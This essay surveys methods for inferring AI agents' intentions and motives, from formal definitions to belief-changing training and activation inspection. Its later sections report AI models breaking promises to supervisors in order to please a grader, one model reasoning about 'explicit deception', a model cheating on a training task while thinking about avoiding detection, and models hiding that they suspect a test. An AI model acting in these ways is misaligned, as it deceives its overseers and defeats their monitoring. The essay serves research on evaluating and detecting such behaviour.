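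In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it, although he knew the fire would.

The same test works for the dice game. A Roller who chooses the fair die, F, gives up 67 cents on average. Suppose the experimenter promises to top up the Responder's share to $2 whatever happens. A Roller who chose F to help the Responder can now switch to the selfish die, S, without leaving the Responder worse off, but a Roller who chose F to look fair will keep choosing it. The experimenter could then promise to tell everyone that the Roller chose F, even if the Roller chose S, and see whether the Roller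 switches.

The test can therefore identify motives as well as intentions, depending on which effect the experimenter guarantees. But it doesn't distinguish ends from means. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and to avoid being switched off on the way.

An agent can have several reasons for the same choice. If a Roller chose F both to help the Responder and to look fair, and either reason was enough, guaranteeing one effect would not change the choice. Ward and colleagues therefore allow the evaluator to guarantee a set of effects together, as long as every effect in the set is needed to change the choice. Without this condition, the evaluator could add any side effect to the set and call it intended.

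The full definition also allows for chance. An agent with policy π intends a set of effects if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

average value of π ≤ average value of π′, with those effects fixed as they would be under π

The evaluator guarantees the effects only in the chance events where this is needed to make the rejected option worth as much as the chosen one. Suppose the same number would come up on either die, and S gives an even split on a 1 or 2, while F gives one on a 1, 2, 3 or 4. A Roller values an even split at 5 and taking everything at 4. F is then worth (4 × 5 + 2 × 4)/6 ≈ 4.67 and S is worth (2 × 5 + 4 × 4)/6 ≈ 4.33. Guaranteeing an even split on a 3 or 4 raises S to 4.67, matching F, while guaranteeing it only on a 3 raises S to just 4.5. So a Roller who chooses F intentionally causes an even split on a 3 or 4, but not on a 1 or 2, when S would have given one too.

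A score should depend on what the Roller was aiming at across all the rolls, which is the same whether a 1 or a 6 came up. It should also allow for mistaken beliefs, as Ward and colleagues' definition does. If a Roller misreads the labels and picks S because they think it is the fair die, they still intended an even split.

The definition works poorly for people who follow rules. A Roller who always chooses the fair die on principle would do so whatever the experimenter guaranteed. The test would show no effect that this Roller was aiming for, though most supporters of the intention standard would want to give them credit.

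### An earlier definition

Ward and colleagues built on Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition of intention. As Ward and colleagues describe it, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it chose its policy partly to influence which outcome occurs, the intended outcome is possible under that policy, and no other possible outcome would be better for the agent.

They object with the example of an app that recommends videos and tries to maximize viewing time. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the app but one it can't influence. The 2018 definition implies that the app intends the viewing that happens when users fall asleep, but not the viewing that its recommendations bring about.

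The same problem would affect a cooperation score. Suppose an agent limits its catch so that the stock can recover, and in a few months a flood also washes in extra fish. Under the 2018 definition, the agent would intend a healthy lake only in the months with a flood. Under Ward and colleagues' version, it gets credit for the months in which the stock recovered because of its restraint.

### Between the best and worst policies

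*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) takes a different approach, which does not require knowing what the agent values. It compares the agent's policy with the policies that make an event most and least likely:

scope of agency = P(max) − P(min)

intention quotient = (P(agent) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

The scope of agency measures how much influence the agent had over the event, and the intention quotient measures how close the agent came to making the event as likely as possible. In the dice game, the chance of an even split is between 1/3 and 2/3, so the scope of agency is the difference, 1/3. A Roller who always chooses F has an intention quotient of 1, one who always chooses S has 0, and one who tosses a coin to decide has 1/2.

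In their case study, the researchers required a scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They then took a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour and 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. By these thresholds, the dice never provide enough evidence, however many times someone chooses F. Dice that gave even splits 5/6 and 1/6 of the time would provide enough, because the scope would be 2/3.

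In the case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. Just before the collision, the car's quotient was 0.73 but its scope was only 0.18, so it could have done little to change the result. The researchers then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. Averaged over 21 scenarios, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, which they counted as evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. When they compared three cars, the quotients were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14, and the result for the car at 0.53 was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios.

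The researchers' broader aim is to distinguish intentional harm from negligent design and from accidents. But their method has only three verdicts: evidence of intentional behaviour, evidence of non-intentional behaviour, and not enough evidence. An investigator can't tell from a quotient of 0.14 whether a collision was due to careless design or bad luck. They would also need a standard for how careful a car should be.

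A high quotient also doesn't show whether an outcome was an aim or a side effect. Burning down the garage is a very reliable way to destroy Alice's car, so Bob would have a high quotient for destroying it. An agent that takes every fish because it wants a big catch would have a high quotient for emptying the lake. An evaluator could use the quotient to find suspicious cases and then apply Ward and colleagues' test to see what the agent intended.

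Calculating the quotient requires an accurate model of everything relevant to the event. The method also treats other agents as part of the environment, so it can't represent an intention that several agents share.

### Do machines have intentions at all?

Many researchers avoid the word "intention" when they write about AI systems. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against describing these systems with terms such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". They also cite a definition of lying for language models that leaves out intention because it "is not clearly defined for LLMs". A sceptic could say that a model that writes "I want us both to do well" has only produced likely text, and that it is a mistake to look for an aim behind it.

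Ward and colleagues reply with a definition of intention that observers can test through behaviour. If an agent limits its catch but stops doing so once the lake is safe without its restraint, then preserving the lake guides its choices as an intention would guide a person's. This test does not show whether the agent experiences wanting anything.

This makes intentions very common. A thermostat stops heating a room that the sun has already warmed, so it seems to intend the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. A company choosing an agent can accept this breadth, because it only needs to know what would make the agent stop cooperating. The breadth is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to blame the agent, because the definition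 seems to cover even thermostats, which nobody blames.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

An observer usually can't see an agent's beliefs or values, but can change its situation and watch what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that this method gives the same answer as their original definition of intention if two conditions hold. The agent must always choose the best policy for its situation, however the observer changes that situation, and it must give up the alternative only for a strictly better result. Real agents meet these conditions only approximately.

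They apply the test to a video game called CoinRun, in which earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Even with a coin directly in front of it, the agent ran to the end of the level, so it had not been trying to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did go for the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin, which suggests it had been trying to get the user medical help. In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple".

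One test went wrong when GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused after the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

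This could easily happen in a test of cooperation. If an evaluator tells a fishing agent that the council will restock the lake, the agent learns that the fish are safe, but the message may also make it think about conservation. A control message could say that the council considered restocking the lake and decided against it. If the agent keeps to the limit in 80 of 100 replays without a message, 78 with the control message and 35 when told the lake will be restocked, then preserving the lake is probably one of its reasons for restraint. Ward and colleagues show only one exchange for each prompt, so their GPT-4 examples are much weaker evidence than replays would be.

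If the guarantee changes nothing, the agent may not care about the lake, or it may not have understood the message. The evaluator should therefore also check that the agent can work out how restocking affects next month's catch.

### Raising the cost

Another test is to make cooperation harder or less rewarding. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. If the date leaves or the shifts get longer, this person will probably stop sooner than someone who wants to help.

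The researchers tested the idea in a simulated orchard with a tall agent and a short one. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit and can't reach the trees. The tall agent can reach and eat everything, but can't tell the colours apart. To help, it has to notice which fruit the short agent is trying to pick, then pick that fruit and drop it. The researchers put a desert between the red and yellow fruit so that helping would keep the tall agent away from food for longer.

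They trained three tall agents to dislike being ahead, by reducing each one's reward by

β × (own recent reward − partner's recent reward), whenever this is positive

If the tall agent's recent reward is 10 and the short agent's is 2, the penalty is 6 when β is 0.75 and 2 when β is 0.25. As the desert grew, the agent with a β of 0.75 kept helping more than the one with 0.5, while the one with 0.25 stopped helping altogether. The test therefore ranked the agents in the order we would expect from their training, but it included only one agent at each setting.

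However, an agent may keep helping only because it is bad at adapting to costs. Mao and colleagues therefore require a second test showing that the agent does respond to costs when its behaviour has no moral importance. They didn't run this test, so they draw no conclusion about their agents' moral cognition.

Even an agent that passed both tests might have a selfish motive. A volunteer who expects a large inheritance from the charity's founder will put up with very long shifts. Persistence shows only how strong a motive is. To identify the motive, an evaluator should also try removing the possible rewards one at a time.

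### Changing what the agent believes

One such reward is a good score. An agent may cooperate only because it thinks its grader likes cooperation. Telling the agent that its grader has different preferences may not work, because the agent might not believe this or might take it for a test.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs through training instead, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and the leadership wants, never how a model behaves, so the models have no described behavior to imitate.

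The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish their coding task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late stage, but only by about two at the early stage. Both models came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and left out safety training, so the figures don't describe a released product.

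The researchers gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because models had tended to assume that everyone wanted the same thing. If a model learns only that graders like a certain style of code, it may adopt the style because it infers that users like it too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please one of the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers think they hadn't trained this version thoroughly enough. They also warn that if the method finds nothing in a new model, the reason may be a problem with the documents or the training.

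The training can affect more than the intended belief. Both sets of documents made the early model break far fewer promises, probably because they drew its attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

An evaluator could adapt this method to cooperation. One copy of the agent would learn that evaluators reward cooperation while customers want hard bargaining, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first cooperated 90% of the time and the second 20%, the agent's score in ordinary tests would be a poor guide to how it treats partners when nobody is grading it. The experiment wouldn't show why the agent wants to please its evaluators. The agent might value their approval for its own sake or want to avoid retraining.

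### What the agent writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes state their aims plainly. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a late-stage model wrote that OpenAI's leadership objected to broken commitments, but that the task would fail its automated tests if the model kept its promise. It decided to make the promise and break it, and called this plan "explicit deception".

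Reasoning that includes a plan to deceive a supervisor is stronger evidence of an agent's intentions than a promise to be fair. An agent that wants a good score has an obvious reason to write that it cares about its partner, but little reason to make up such a plan.

A lack of incriminating reasoning is much weaker evidence. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 models wrote about their grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of runs, a model acted this way without writing about the grader. The true share may be higher, because in some runs a model may have written about the grader without acting on it.

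Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which encourages the first copy to write informative descriptions.

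This method can reveal things a model doesn't write down. It indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translated activations showed it thinking about how to avoid detection.

However, the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Two people could agree that "the fish are biting" means "the price has gone up" and pass information perfectly, but mislead anyone who took their words literally. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found a similar effect after first teaching a translator to make implausible statements and then training it in the usual way. The translator reconstructed activations almost as accurately as an ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. Neuronpedia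 (2026), which hosts some of these tools, warns that they can produce incorrect explanations.

Changing an agent's activations to see whether its choices change is more convincing than translating the activations, because it tests whether a representation affects what the agent does. A translation shows at most that the information is present. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5 in which suppressing the model's internal representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

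Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes less revealing, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Translations of activations can be wrong, so an evaluator should not base a cooperation score on them alone, but could use them to decide which outcome to guarantee or which reward to remove next.

### When the evidence agrees

Suppose a fishing agent takes more fish once the lake is safe, writes about next year's stock, and has activations that translate into worries about overfishing. Suppose also that each finding is four times as likely if the agent is trying to preserve the lake as it is otherwise. If the findings' errors are independent, together they raise the odds that the agent is trying to preserve the lake from even to 4³ = 64 to 1, or about 98%. But if the agent recognized the test and adjusted its behavior throughout,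 all three findings could be wrong for the same reason. In the worst case, the second and third add nothing, and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%.

Agreement would be good evidence that preserving the lake is one of the agent's reasons for restraint in situations like those tested. It wouldn't show whether the agent cares about the other fishers or wants to protect its own future catch. The evaluator could test this by guaranteeing the agent's future income and seeing whether it still holds back. But the agent's reasons might change with further training, and they might be too weak to restrain it when much more money is at stake.

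When the sources disagree, the agent's actions are usually the best guide to what it will do in similar situations. The AISI replays showed this, as Claude Mythos 5's answers did not match its attacks.

### Is this just a test of policy?

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation, including those in which an outcome is guaranteed. Two agents with the same policy would therefore respond identically to every guarantee, and Ward and colleagues' behavioural test would assign them the same intentions. The same is true of tests that make an action less rewarding for the agent, so both kinds of test are tests of policy in carefully chosen situations.

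The idea of intention is still useful for choosing which situations to test. An evaluator who picked them at random might never include a lake that is safe whatever the agent does, because such lakes are rare. But that case distinguishes an agent that wants to preserve the fish from one that takes ten tons out of habit. Knowing which kind of agent it is also helps predict what it will do with a forest or a shared budget, where a habit of taking ten tons doesn't apply.

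Højmark and colleagues' method retrains the agent. It could therefore distinguish between two agents that have the same policy but would respond differently to retraining on the same documents, which no test of their present policies could do.
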